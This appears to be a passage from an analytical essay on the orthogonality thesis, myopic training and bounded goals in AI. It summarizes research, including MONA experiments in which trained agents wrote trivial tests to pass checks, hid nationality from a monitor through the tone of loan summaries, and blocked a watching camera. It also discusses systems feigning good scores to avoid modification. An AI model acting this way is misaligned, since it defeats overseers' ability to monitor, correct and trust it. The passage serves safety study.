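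Armstrong asked why this seemed plausible, and whether it would still seem plausible if "philosophical ability" were replaced with "mathematical ability". The commenter answered that, among the minds we know, those that use philosophy to improve how they make decisions also tend to use it to choose their goals, and that philosophers dislike anything arbitrary. Another participant replied that avoiding arbitrary beliefs helps an agent achieve its goal, but giving up an arbitrary goal does not.

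That seems right for an agent that already has a definite goal, but it may not apply to minds like ours. One commenter doubts that people have goals in this strict sense, and wonders whether evolution almost always produces creatures that have to find their goals through philosophy. But this would at most explain why evolved minds converge, and the team in the example could use methods other than evolution.

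The team might also avoid the threshold. In the discussion of Armstrong's 2012 post, a commenter suggests that a paperclip maximizer would stop improving itself just below the level at which it would convert. Another points out that the maximizer would have to know where that level was. Armstrong proposes linking many AIs, each safely below the threshold, into a "superorganism" that pursues the chosen goal very efficiently.

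### The charitable chess computer

Armstrong thinks much of the appeal of the idea of convergence comes from its wording. It sounds plausible that all rational beings would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all extremely efficient algorithms would accomplish the same task. He borrows a question from Paul Crowley, an online commenter, who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

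Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades without developing any concern for people, so great skill at a task doesn't by itself create that concern. However, a chess program has no concept of hunger, and most critics would say it has the wrong kind of intelligence. Müller and Cannon used a Go machine to argue in the opposite direction, that a machine able to think about robbing banks could also think about ethics.

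We can answer the critics by imagining that the chess computer gains knowledge in stages. It learns how electricity works so that it can keep itself running, then how its opponents think, and then how economies and farms work. By the end, it knows who is hungry and how to feed them. The critics have to explain why knowing this would make the computer do it. They don't have to identify the lesson that makes it want to help people, since the change could be gradual, like a child becoming an adult. But if the computer uses each new piece of knowledge to win chess games, it will presumably use a larger amount of knowledge for the same purpose.

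### A machine that only answers questions

Armstrong's argument about oracles tries to show how someone could construct an agent with any chosen goal. In premises, with paperclips as the goal, it runs as follows:

1. There could be an oracle that truthfully answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action, and does so far better than any human.
2. It could answer questions about paperclips as well as any others.
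3. A much simpler device could ask the oracle about possible plans, compare the answers and carry out the plan that leads to the most paperclips.
4. The oracle and the device together would be a superintelligent agent with the goal of making paperclips.
5. So such an agent could exist.

In Armstrong's version, the device is a human-level AI that already has the goal. But a much cruder device might also work, because it only has to choose the plan *a* with the largest N(a), the oracle's estimate of how many paperclips will result.

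Suppose the device queries the oracle about three plans. The oracle predicts that buying a wire factory would lead to 40 million paperclips, inventing a better machine to 3 billion, and taking over the steel industry by fraud to 2 trillion. The device commits the fraud. The oracle could also have correctly predicted how many people the fraud would ruin, but the device never queries it about this because its rule doesn't use that information. An engineer could build an agent that saves forests by replacing N(a) with the predicted number of hectares saved and leaving the oracle unchanged.

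The first premise is the most controversial. A critic who thinks that every superintelligence becomes benevolent will expect the oracle to do so too, and then to recognize what the device was doing and refuse to answer, or lie. An oracle that answers truthfully whatever the questioner intends is already a rather narrow sort of superintelligence, so the argument can't persuade someone who denies that one could exist.

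But the denial is hard to defend, because even a benevolent superintelligence has to predict the results of its actions and choose among them. As Armstrong says, the critics must hold that this ability works only in a machine with certain goals and would vanish if the goals changed. In a comment on Armstrong's 2012 post, Yudkowsky calls it mysterious that engineers could build a system that generates actions, predicts their consequences and selects among them by one criterion, but not one that selects by any other.

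Another commenter there, XiXiDu, finds this less mysterious. If a superintelligence necessarily adopts the true morality, it can't reject that morality, just as an oracle can't give a wrong answer and remain an oracle. A third, khafra, agrees that he couldn't build a working AI that thinks 1 + 1 = 3, but says he could build simple AIs that use arithmetic for very different ends. For example, the method a robot uses to map its surroundings and track its own position would work equally well in a rescue robot and in one that hunts people down.

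Armstrong even suggests a way to exploit a machine that loves humanity. Its makers promise it something it values highly in return for one day's work on paperclips. That evening they switch it off without keeping the promise, and the next morning they make the same offer to a fresh copy. A superintelligence might well see through this, and Armstrong admits that the trick may not work. But he argues that the critics must also rule out every other trick, including those nobody has thought of yet.

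The second premise is much more plausible. The number of paperclips a factory will produce depends on wire, machines and markets. An oracle that could predict this number when a charity asked could also predict it when the device asked, unless its ability to answer depended on who was asking.

The third premise holds only if the device has good plans to ask about. If a plan involves ten decisions with ten options each, there are ten billion plans, far too many for a simple device to go through. The device could instead take one decision at a time and ask, for each option, how many paperclips there would be if it chose that option and made the best choices for paperclips from then on. That takes ten questions per decision, or a hundred altogether. But to answer them, the oracle has to find the best later choices itself, so it must be good at planning for a goal it doesn't share.

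### Planning for somebody else's goal

People often plan for goals they don't share. Yudkowsky imagines that aliens credibly offer humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual difficulty planning how to make paperclips. They would ask how many paperclips each policy would produce and look for policies that produce a lot. They would also keep growing food, since they couldn't make many paperclips if they starved.

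He concludes that an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them as one that made them for pay, because both would have to answer the same questions. On this view, a lack of curiosity about anything else wouldn't hold a paperclip maximizer back, because a competent one would study electromagnetism if doing so would eventually lead to more paperclips.

A human contractor would refuse some jobs. Most people wouldn't turn their families into paperclips at any price, partly because they want the money for their families. But a contractor can still work out how to do a job they would refuse, just as military planners work out how to win wars they hope never to fight.

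The aliens' offer shows that minds with other goals can plan for paperclips, but it doesn't show that a machine could have paperclips as its own final goal. Armstrong argues for this with a thought experiment about someone with a gun to their head. The victim will work hard at whatever the gunman wants, and the threat doesn't make the victim less intelligent. He proposes combining victim and gunman in one machine. One part is a human-level AI whose overriding goal is to survive. The other part measures progress towards the goal of making paperclips, and punishes or erases the first part if there isn't enough. This second part only needs to be intelligent enough to count paperclips.

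Yudkowsky describes a discovery that would count against his view. An agent that wants paperclips must be able to work out how to keep wanting them and what kind of successor would want them too. If these questions turned out to be especially hard to answer for every goal except kindness, a kind agent paid to make paperclips might outthink one that really wanted them.

### Is it really intelligent?

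According to the fourth premise, the oracle and the device would together be a superintelligent agent. A critic might agree that such a machine could exist but deny that it is a single mind. The oracle understands what is going on but has no interest in paperclips, and the device that pursues them understands almost nothing. No part of the machine both understands what the machine is doing and chooses to do it, so no part can reflect on the goal and give it up.

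The two parts could cooperate more closely than this suggests. The device could ask the oracle what would happen if it adopted a different goal, and the oracle would answer that there would be fewer paperclips. The device could also ask what a wise person would think of its present goal, and get an excellent answer. If the critic says this isn't reflection because the answer doesn't change what the device does, then the critic counts a machine as intelligent only if reflection would change its goal. No intelligent machine would then keep a narrow goal, but only because of how the critic defines "intelligent".

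Yudkowsky compares this to the "No True Scotsman" move, in which someone defends a claim about all Scotsmen by saying that any exception isn't a true Scotsman. Russell made a similar complaint about Pinker's use of the word. The oracle and its device would endanger people as much as if the two formed a single mind.

The disagreement is still substantial if the critic predicts that a machine with a narrow goal would perform worse. A commenter called Paul on Yudkowsky's page thinks 99% confidence in orthogonality is far too high, and suggests where the inefficiency might come from. A powerful agent may contain many internal processes, some of which are good at spreading themselves but useless for its goal. An agent that didn't mind what it turned into could save the effort of suppressing them. Complicated goals might also slow an agent down a little, because it would have to take them into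 account at every level of its thinking.

But a small handicap might not matter much. Paul imagines two projects racing to take over the world, whose productivity varies at random by a factor of about two. A project with a 5% disadvantage would still win about 48% of the time. He also thinks that if orthogonality fails, it is much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips, so his doubts give little reason to hope that intelligence will make machines kind.

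### A machine that no one can build

Müller and Cannon contrast general intelligence with AIXI, an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its observations, gives more weight to shorter ones, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No program can carry out this calculation exactly.

AIXI will pursue any reward signal that its designer supplies, so it refutes the claim that every conceivable powerful agent must be moral. The obvious objection is that AIXI poses no threat because nobody can build it. Armstrong tries to answer this by imagining an AIXI-like super-agent that has to design an AI small enough to exist in our world and serve the super-agent's goal. Even if the super-agent is impossible, the AI it designs would be possible.

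The super-agent thought experiment makes the critics' position more vivid, but it doesn't show that the position is false. The critics think that even the best paperclip maximizer that could exist in our world would be a poor one. The super-agent would find the best one, but it couldn't find a good design if none exists.

AIXI also pursues reward rather than paperclips. The draft of *General purpose intelligence* said that AIXI would work with any utility function. A commenter pointed out that AIXI can maximize only a reward that reaches it through its senses, not a feature of the world outside. If engineers rewarded it through a camera that counted paperclips, pictures of paperclips would earn it the same reward as real ones. The published paper refers to a reward signal instead. AIXI is therefore a model of a single-minded reward seeker, which is almost as narrow as a paperclip maximizer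 but a different kind of agent.

The simplest models of this kind can't modify themselves, so critics could still argue that reflection would change their goals. Yudkowsky cites work on agents that reflect on themselves and keep their goals, whatever those goals are. As of early 2017, these agents needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. If that means 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps for a statement of size *n*, a statement of size 10 would take more than 10³⁰⁸ steps. He argues that the critics must say that engineers could make such a design efficient if its goal were to protect all sentient life, but not if its goal were to make paperclips. He knows of no reason to expect this, though no one has shown that engineers could make it efficient for either goal.

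### Goals that intelligence does exclude

Armstrong admits that the orthogonality thesis is false if we take it literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. Bostrom's example is a mind that wants to be stupid. Another is an agent that wants to impress people who want it to be inefficient. A third is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would be if it were more intelligent. A reasoner's Gödel statement is, roughly, a truth that that reasoner can't prove, so the agent couldn't achieve its goal if it became more intelligent.

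Yudkowsky also excludes goals that are too complex to use. An agent would never get much done if describing its goal took five planets' worth of material, or if it needed twenty years each time it checked what the goal was. He also excludes goals that dictate how the agent must think, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips.

Goals that can't be achieved are not exceptions to the thesis, because an agent can still pursue them. An agent can try to disprove a basic rule of logic, for example, and Armstrong notes that mathematicians have occasionally attempted something like it. Goals that are achievable but hopelessly difficult to plan for are not exceptions either, because an agent paid to pursue them would do no better than one that wanted them for their own sake.

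This list may not be complete. A commenter on Yudkowsky's page mentions circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Defenders of the thesis usually say that these aren't goals. The commenter worries that if they exclude every goal that turns out to be incompatible with intelligence, their thesis will become true by definition. *The domain of orthogonality* argues that if any moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, they would rule out a large share of the combinations of goals and intelligence.

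The worry is reasonable, but the goal of making paperclips isn't circular, doesn't refer to the agent's intelligence and is very easy to describe. The critics would have to find a new kind of exception that covers simple, consistent goals about ordinary objects. Moral truths that motivate agents could provide one, if such truths exist.

### Possible and likely

The reductio supports the conclusion that if a machine could answer factual questions with superhuman accuracy, whatever the questioner intended, then someone could in principle turn it into a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. If such an oracle could exist, a narrow superintelligence is possible, and we can't infer that a machine has good goals just because it is intelligent. Anyone who denies that the oracle could exist has to explain why accurate prediction should require a conscience.

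None of this makes a paperclip maximizer likely. Wei Dai, commenting on Armstrong's 2012 post, suggests that the only practical way to build a superintelligence might severely restrict its goals. Engineers might have to imitate evolution, or copy the smartest human brains into computers and let the copies modify themselves. Oracles and planning tools might fail to match human beings until a superintelligence already existed. In that case, Armstrong's composite would be possible, but the first superintelligences would be quite different.

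A narrow goal might also be possible but unstable. A commenter on the draft of *General purpose intelligence* supposes that any small drift in a machine's values would carry it towards the right ones. Its makers would then have to work deliberately to prevent the drift, so nobody could build a dangerous machine through carelessness alone. The reductio doesn't rule out such instability, because the team in its example is trying as hard as it can to keep the goal fixed.

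For people who build AI, Armstrong thinks the orthogonality thesis is mainly a warning that they will have to work to give a machine good goals, because intelligence alone won't guarantee them. He doesn't claim that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated, so that a superintelligence is as likely to want one thing as another, though the word "orthogonal" can suggest this. In his draft, he predicted that the thesis would "have pretty much collapsed" by the eve of the first AIs, because people would by then know how engineers were building them and could expect either the goals the designers wanted or particular mistakes.

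## Can an agent that ignores the future be superintelligent?

The paperclip maximizer wants only paperclips, but it is willing to wait millions of years for them. An agent can also be narrow in time, caring only about its next answer or the next hour. Planning is a large part of intelligence, and people who never think about next month tend to do badly, so such an agent might seem unable to be very clever.

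### The price of waiting

Economists and AI researchers usually describe patience with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which an agent multiplies the value of a reward for each step it must wait. If the agent expects rewards r₀ now, r₁ after one step, r₂ after two and so on, it values the whole sequence at

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

and chooses the course of action with the highest expected V. Suppose it can have either 1 now or 100 one step later:

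| Discount factor | 1 now is worth | 100 one step later is worth | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Take 1 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 0.5 | Take 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50 | Wait |

The choice changes at a discount factor of 0.01, where waiting is worth exactly 1. The first two agents make the same choice here, but the second would wait for any reward above 200, while the first wouldn't wait for a reward of any size.

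This difference matters when the future reward is enormous. A paperclip maximizer with a discount factor of 0.5 per year would be very impatient by human standards. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁷ grams, enough for that many one-gram paperclips if all of it were usable. If converting it took 30 years, the machine would value the result today at 6 × 10²⁷ × 0.5³⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁸ paperclips. It would value a factory that made a million paperclips a day forever at less than a billion paperclips, so it would prefer to convert the planet. If the conversion took 100 years, the result would be worth less than a hundredth of a paperclip today. Heavy discounting therefore shortens an agent's plans but doesn't guarantee that they are harmless.

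A discount factor also means little without the length of a step. At 0.99 per year, a reward loses half its value if it is delayed by about 69 years. At 0.99 per action, a machine that acts a thousand times a second halves the value of a reward for every 0.07 seconds of delay.

### Caring and predicting

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) describes an agent by its utility function, beliefs and discount factor. Because these are separate settings, an engineer could lower the discount factor to 0 without changing the beliefs. The agent could then forecast the next century's climate and still act as though that century didn't matter.

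Like the stock-picking oracle, such an agent may need to know a great deal, even about the distant future, to earn its immediate reward. Suppose a panel of experts reads and scores its fifty-year energy plan this afternoon. The agent has no reason to care whether the plan works. If it notices a flaw that the panel will miss, and fixing the flaw would make the plan look worse, it will leave the flaw in.

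So temporal myopia doesn't prevent an agent from being superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. An agent with a discount factor of 0 also has no reason to make itself more patient, as the critics might reply it would, because the benefits would all come later and it gives them no weight.

Tětek and colleagues studied agents that can rewrite themselves. They found that if an agent chooses perfectly by its own standards but has a discount factor its makers would consider wrong, the ability to rewrite itself doesn't increase its worst-case losses. Such an agent doesn't change itself in ways it considers harmful.

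An agent that chooses slightly badly is in more danger. If its rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each choice can fall short of the best one by at most ε, then the most it can lose by step t through changes to itself is roughly

ε / γᵗ⁻¹,

up to a ceiling of 1/(1 − γ), which is everything it could have earned from then on. With ε = 0.01, the loss can reach the ceiling by step 67 if γ is 0.9, and by step 9 if γ is 0.5. An impatient agent hardly notices a change that will ruin it in ten steps, so a small error is enough to let the change through. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do so badly. More skill would make the errors smaller, but it wouldn't make the agent any more patient.

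### Changing one's mind about waiting

Some kinds of impatience give a clever agent a reason to change itself. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) mention in *Time Consistent Discounting* that many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Thirty days after making the first choice, these people would like to reverse it.

No single discount factor produces this pattern. Under the formula above, which economists call exponential discounting, one extra day always multiplies the value of a reward by γ, however far off the day is. Hyperbolic discounting instead divides a reward by 1 + κd, where d is the delay and κ sets the degree of impatience. With delays in days and κ = 1, the values in dollars are:

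| | $100 in 30 days | $110 in 31 days | $100 today | $110 tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 21.46 | 22.43 | 100 | 104.50 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 4.24 | 4.20 | 100 | 99 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1 | 3.23 | 3.44 | 100 | 55 |

The first agent waits both times, and the second takes the smaller sum both times. The hyperbolic agent at first intends to wait for the larger sum. When the $100 is nine days away, it becomes indifferent, and after that it prefers the $100.

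The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if the weight of a reward depends only on how far off it is, exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to such reversals. Two rewards that are 30 and 31 days away today will be 29 and 30 days away tomorrow. For an agent's preference between them never to change, the ratio between their weights has to stay the same as the days pass. Each extra day of delay must therefore multiply the weight by the same number, γ.

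Lattimore and Hutter extend this result to agents whose discounting changes with age. Such an agent is consistent if and only if the ratio between the weights of any two future dates never changes. An agent that ignores everything after a fixed date, such as the end of its working life, can meet this condition, but one that always looks exactly two steps ahead can't, because its horizon moves forward with each step.

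### Naive and sophisticated choosers

A naive chooser makes the best plan by its present preferences and assumes it will stick to that plan, while a sophisticated chooser predicts its own changes of mind and takes them into account.

*Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) uses the example of a smoker who can either quit at some cost and die peacefully, or never quit and die painfully. Suppose that quitting costs him 10 this year and 60% more with each year he waits, that a painful death would cost as much as quitting at that time, and that he divides each future cost by 1 plus the number of years until it arrives. Quitting now costs 10. Quitting next year would cost 16, which feels like 8, and quitting in two years would cost 25.6, which feels like about 8.5. So he plans to quit next year. When next year comes, every cost is 60% higher, but waiting one more year still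 seems best, so he keeps putting it off and never quits.

A sophisticated smoker reasons backwards from the end. In the last two years he would never quit, because the painful death would feel less bad than quitting. With three years left, he therefore chooses between quitting, which feels like 10, and a death that feels like 10.24, so he quits. With four or five years left he can wait until there are three, but with six he quits immediately, and so on. If he has thirty years left, he quits today. The two smokers have the same preferences and know the same facts about tobacco, but the sophisticated one also knows how he will choose later.

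A sophisticated chooser can also bind itself. The hyperbolic agent in the table would pay up to 21 cents today for a contract that locked in the $110. A machine that could rewrite its own code might go further and permanently keep the weights it gives today to each future date. Lattimore and Hutter's result implies that this would make the machine consistent. The machine would also become much more patient in the long run, since hyperbolic weights for day 1,000 and day 1,001 are nearly equal. In this case the critics are right that a superintelligence would probably lose some of its short-sightedness.

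But an exponential agent has nothing to repair. If the smoker has a discount factor of 0.5 per year, quitting next year feels like 8, quitting the year after feels like 6.4, and the figure keeps falling with each further year of delay. He plans from the start never to quit, and he never changes his mind. *Being serious about non-commitment* explains that under a constant discount rate, the passage of time alone can't reverse a preference. He gains nothing by throwing away his cigarettes, because he expects every later self to agree with him. Someone might still call his impatience irrational in itself, like indifference to future Tuesdays, but foresight wouldn't answer that objection.

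A little foresight can be worse than none. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment in which an agent can collect a single reward at any step, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. An agent that always counts only the rewards at the current step and the next will keep waiting for the larger one and never collect anything. An agent that counts only the current step's reward takes the 1/2 immediately. Many game-playing programs also search a fixed number of moves ahead, but Lattimore and Hutter say this rarely seems to cause serious problems in games.

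### Does short-sighted training make a short-sighted agent?

These results describe agents with a stipulated discount factor. Engineers set a discount factor for training, but the trained system may not act as if it had that one.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own past self. At each step, the agent cooperates or defects. Defecting always earns it half a point more now but one point less at the next step. An agent with a discount factor above 0.5 should cooperate, while one with a discount factor of 0 should always defect.

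With simple training at a discount factor of 0, the agents nearly always defected, as expected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate. A learner that happened to cooperate had a higher score by the time the procedure compared them, so the procedure tended to copy it, even though no individual learner gained from looking ahead.

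The same thing could happen without a second layer of selection. Krueger and colleagues trained five agents with a discount factor of 0, using Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent continually updates its estimate of each action's value. Three of the five still cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time. An agent that cooperated had usually cooperated a moment earlier too, so it tended to be in a good position when it cooperated, and this raised its estimate of the value of cooperating.

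A remedy called context swapping moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited another. It restored defection to near-normal levels in most versions of the game, but didn't work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training had made the recommender more accurate but also shifted readers' interests faster and further.

These systems were tiny, and cooperating with oneself one step later is very different from having a secret plan. But the experiments show that setting the discount factor to 0 doesn't guarantee a myopic agent if another part of the process selects for later results. A company that trained many short-sighted models and kept the ones that had earned the most by the end of the year would be doing something similar.

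More worryingly, a system that had somehow acquired a long-term goal might score well on every short task to keep its developers from changing it. Short-sighted training would reward this system as much as one that cared only about the task, so good scores couldn't distinguish them. Even a perfect score wouldn't show how likely training is to produce the first kind of system.

Language models are a more reassuring example. Developers first train them to predict the next word of existing text. A model that optimized the predictability of its whole output could write "blah" over and over, making a few bad predictions at the start so that later ones would be very easy. Models trained this way don't generally do this, because training didn't reward them for making later words easier to predict.

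### Far-sighted approval

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to make use of short-sighted training in *MONA*. Its full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and it trains the agent to choose the action that maximizes

r(immediate) + r(approval),

where the second term is the overseer's reward for actions that should pay off later. The paper proves that, under its model of the two methods, ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to control every later state and reward, while MONA gives it an incentive to control only the current state and its two current rewards.

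The researchers compared the methods in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor code that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

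In the second setting, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, and an English teacher with the same finances as having very little disposable income. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on the form didn't affect its decisions.

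The third was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

The overseer has to base approval on their own judgment of the plan, because the problem returns if approval depends on results. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on what a frozen copy of the decision-maker did with each summary. The model learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again.

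Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect approval in the grid with approval from simple trained classifiers. In the data released with the original work, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, and the MONA agent did what its designers wanted 99.9% of the time. Heath's best agent with learned approval never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. As Heath says, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety. The pilot suggests that good approval may be hard to supply.

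Even good approval can limit what an agent learns. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. MONA would probably not have taught it that move, since no human overseer would have approved of it in advance. The DeepMind researchers don't recommend the method for today's systems, where they think developers can usually still detect and correct reward hacking. They also stress that it doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, and that it removes the incentive for multi-step schemes without guaranteeing good behaviour. An agent might carry out the first half of a long scheme by accident, or might have learned to favour such schemes elsewhere in its training.

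### Is the future worth the trouble?

Some computer scientists argue that engineers will have little reason to build machines with long-term goals. They distinguish work that people can judge when it is finished, such as a program or the design of a bridge, from strategies that people can judge only years later, such as a plan for running a company. They expect AI to be superb at the first kind of work but to have less of an advantage at the second.

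Their main reason is that the world is chaotic. A supercomputer forecasts tomorrow's weather much better than a farmer, but for a day six months from now neither can do much better than the seasonal average. If politics and markets are similar, a superintelligence would do no better than a sensible rule of thumb beyond some time horizon. They also point out that engineers, lawyers and doctors scored higher on Swedish army entrance tests than chief executives and politicians. A firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers might then be able to compete with a firm run entirely by AI, and people could use short-sighted machines to defend themselves against a long-sighted one.

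They add that long-term goals are hard to train. Suppose a learner gets its reward only at the end of a task, and each step carries a 1% risk of a dead end. It finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts.

The Swedish scores are weak evidence. Charm, connections and luck also affect whom boards and voters choose, which would lower the leaders' average score even if every extra point of intelligence made them better at the job. The scores also cover only the human range, so they can't show what happens far beyond it.

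The argument from chaos has a bigger gap. We can predict that an agent with more money, more computers and better technology will be better placed to deal with the future, even if we can't predict details such as the price of steel in thirty years. Wealth and technology have grown for centuries, rather than settling around an average as the weather does. A long-term plan could therefore be quite simple, and most of its steps could be short tasks of the kind these computer scientists expect AI to excel at, such as breaking into computers.

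The training argument applies only when the reward comes at the end. Developers can reward progress along the way, and they may lengthen the horizon themselves. If a programming model learned to write code that passed review but broke a week later, an obvious remedy would be to grade it on how well the code was running after a month. Each such correction would be sensible, but this one would give the model a reason to influence whatever happened during that month.

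The case for short-term goals shows that short-sighted machines could be extremely useful, but a machine with longer-term aims might still have an advantage over them.

### Long projects with borrowed foresight

A myopic machine could contribute to a long project if someone else decided which of its work to reward. A mason who cared only about his daily wage could likewise help build a cathedral that took a century to finish, as long as someone else decided which stones were worth paying for.

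Suppose a machine with a discount factor of 0 can sell a bag of seedlings for an immediate reward of 1 or plant them for no immediate reward. Without other incentives, it sells them. If an overseer expects an orchard to be valuable and gives an immediate approval reward of 5 for planting, the machine plants them. The next day it prunes or waters for the same reason. After ten years there is an orchard, although the machine never gave any weight to the fruit.

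The overseer's judgment limits what such a machine will learn to do, but the machine can still outperform an expert. The DeepMind researchers prove that if the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after it, an agent that always picks the action with the highest approval will do at least as well as the expert. It can improve on the expert's choice at every step while relying on the expert's view of what follows. If approval were based on the best possible policy, the agent would act optimally. But the overseer would then have to know how valuable each position was under that policy, and people would want a superintelligence largely to provide such knowledge.

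The machine would also have a reason to deceive its overseer. If it could earn 9 points of approval by making a bare field look like a promising orchard, it would do that instead of planting. It wouldn't spend years preparing the deception, but a superintelligence might not need that long to mislead someone.

An overseer who couldn't judge the machine's proposals could ask a stronger predictor for help, perhaps another AI. But if the second AI planned far ahead for a goal of its own and approved proposals that served it, the two machines together would pursue that goal over the long term, and the first machine's short horizon wouldn't protect anyone. Armstrong's oracle and device would together pursue paperclips in much the same way.

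The length of a step matters here too. Even a machine that cares only about the next hour might do a great deal of damage if that would raise its score within the hour. The DeepMind researchers say the step should be safely shorter than the time an agent would need to do something unacceptably dangerous. They expect this to severely constrain a strongly superhuman system, and they don't know how short its steps would have to be.

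## Would a narrow goal, or prudence, make it hold back?

A machine could keep its narrow goal and still limit itself enough to do little harm. The goal might be small enough to finish, as a collector stops buying stamps when the album is full. Or the machine might want more but decide that going after it is too risky.

### Exactly a million paperclips

Giving an AI a limited goal may not make it stop once it has reached that goal. In his 2014 book, Bostrom considers an AI whose final goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it can never be completely sure that it made the right number, because a sensor may have failed or it may have miscounted. If it values only getting the number right, it has a reason to take any step that makes success slightly more likely. It therefore keeps counting and builds better instruments to count with.

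Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, gives the example of a powerful AI that has to clean the dust from exactly one room without damaging the furniture. It might use up a large share of the world's resources rechecking its work.

Suppose the machine's objective is worth 1 if there are exactly a million paperclips and 0 otherwise. The expected value is then the machine's confidence that there are exactly a million. Raising that confidence from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 0.0009. Using up steel, electricity or a whole continent subtracts nothing, so the machine will use any amount of resources to gain that 0.0009.

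Engineers could change this by adding a cost term, so that the machine maximizes

V = P − kC,

where P is the probability that the count is right, C is the quantity of resources used and k is the price of each unit. Suppose that every check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt and costs 0.0001 on this scale:

| Check | Confidence before | Confidence after | Gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
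| First | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.0089 |
| Second | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 0.0008 |
| Third | 0.9999 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 | −0.00001 |

The machine stops after the second check. The penalty doesn't have to be very accurate. Even if the engineers set it a hundred million times too low, the machine would make only ten checks.

Deciding what C should include is harder. If C includes only the steel the machine buys, then stealing steel or harming people adds nothing to C. If C includes all the steel that anyone uses, the machine has a reason to stop other people from using steel. This is Russell's problem of the incomplete list again, with a list of costs instead of goals.

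### Good enough

Another remedy is to let the machine settle for a good enough result, which economists call satisficing. It might accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing a million paperclips. Suppose ordering the paperclips from an existing factory has a 97% chance of success, building a new factory has a 99% chance, and seizing the world's steel and covering the planet with counting machines has a 99.9999% chance.

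A maximizer would choose the third plan. A satisficer finds all three acceptable, and its rule doesn't favour the factory order over the seizure. If it adopts the first acceptable plan it finds, the outcome depends on where it starts looking. Most people would think of ordering from a factory first, but a machine that searches differently might not.

Yudkowsky adds in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that a satisficer may not remain one, because building a maximizer is also an acceptable way to get a good enough result. He compares it to a very lazy person whose laziest option might be to build hard-working genies to serve them. A lazy AI might likewise build a successor that isn't lazy, or rewrite its own code.

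This shows that satisficing permits the creation of a maximizer, but not that it makes one likely. Writing a tireless new program could take far more effort than ordering from a factory. It becomes attractive mainly if the machine counts its own effort and ignores that of its helpers. A satisficer that chose the acceptable plan requiring the least effort and resources, including those of its helpers and successors, would have little reason to build a maximizer. But most of the restraint would then come from minimizing effort and resources, and the engineers would still have to decide what to count.

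### Tasks that end

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks much useful work is naturally limited. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he uses the orthogonality thesis to argue against instrumental convergence. If any level of intelligence can serve more or less any goal, it can serve the goal of completing one task of limited scope and duration. For such a task, he argues, a long effort to gather resources or ensure one's own survival "would offer no net benefit, and indeed, would waste resources".

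Drexler's example is Google's translation system, which has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given. Making it more intelligent would improve the translation without widening the goal. It could also know a lot about history, sport and human motives, since that knowledge helps with translation, and still do nothing but translate. He adds that developers who train a system hard for efficiency will tend to eliminate wasteful planning about anything outside the task.

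A narrow goal isn't enough to make a task limited in this way. Drexler himself recalls Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarking that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could lead a machine to convert everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Similarly, a superintelligence that wanted the best possible translation of a single sentence might take over every computer on Earth to work out what the author had meant.

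The real translation system does nothing of the kind because its program runs for a certain number of steps, produces a sentence and halts, rather than stopping once it judges the sentence good enough. Drexler's services also have to finish "without undue cost or delay", so his tasks come with a budget and a deadline, which Bostrom's goal of making a million paperclips lacked. The two cases are compatible, and together they suggest that a goal limits a machine when it limits the effort as well as the result.

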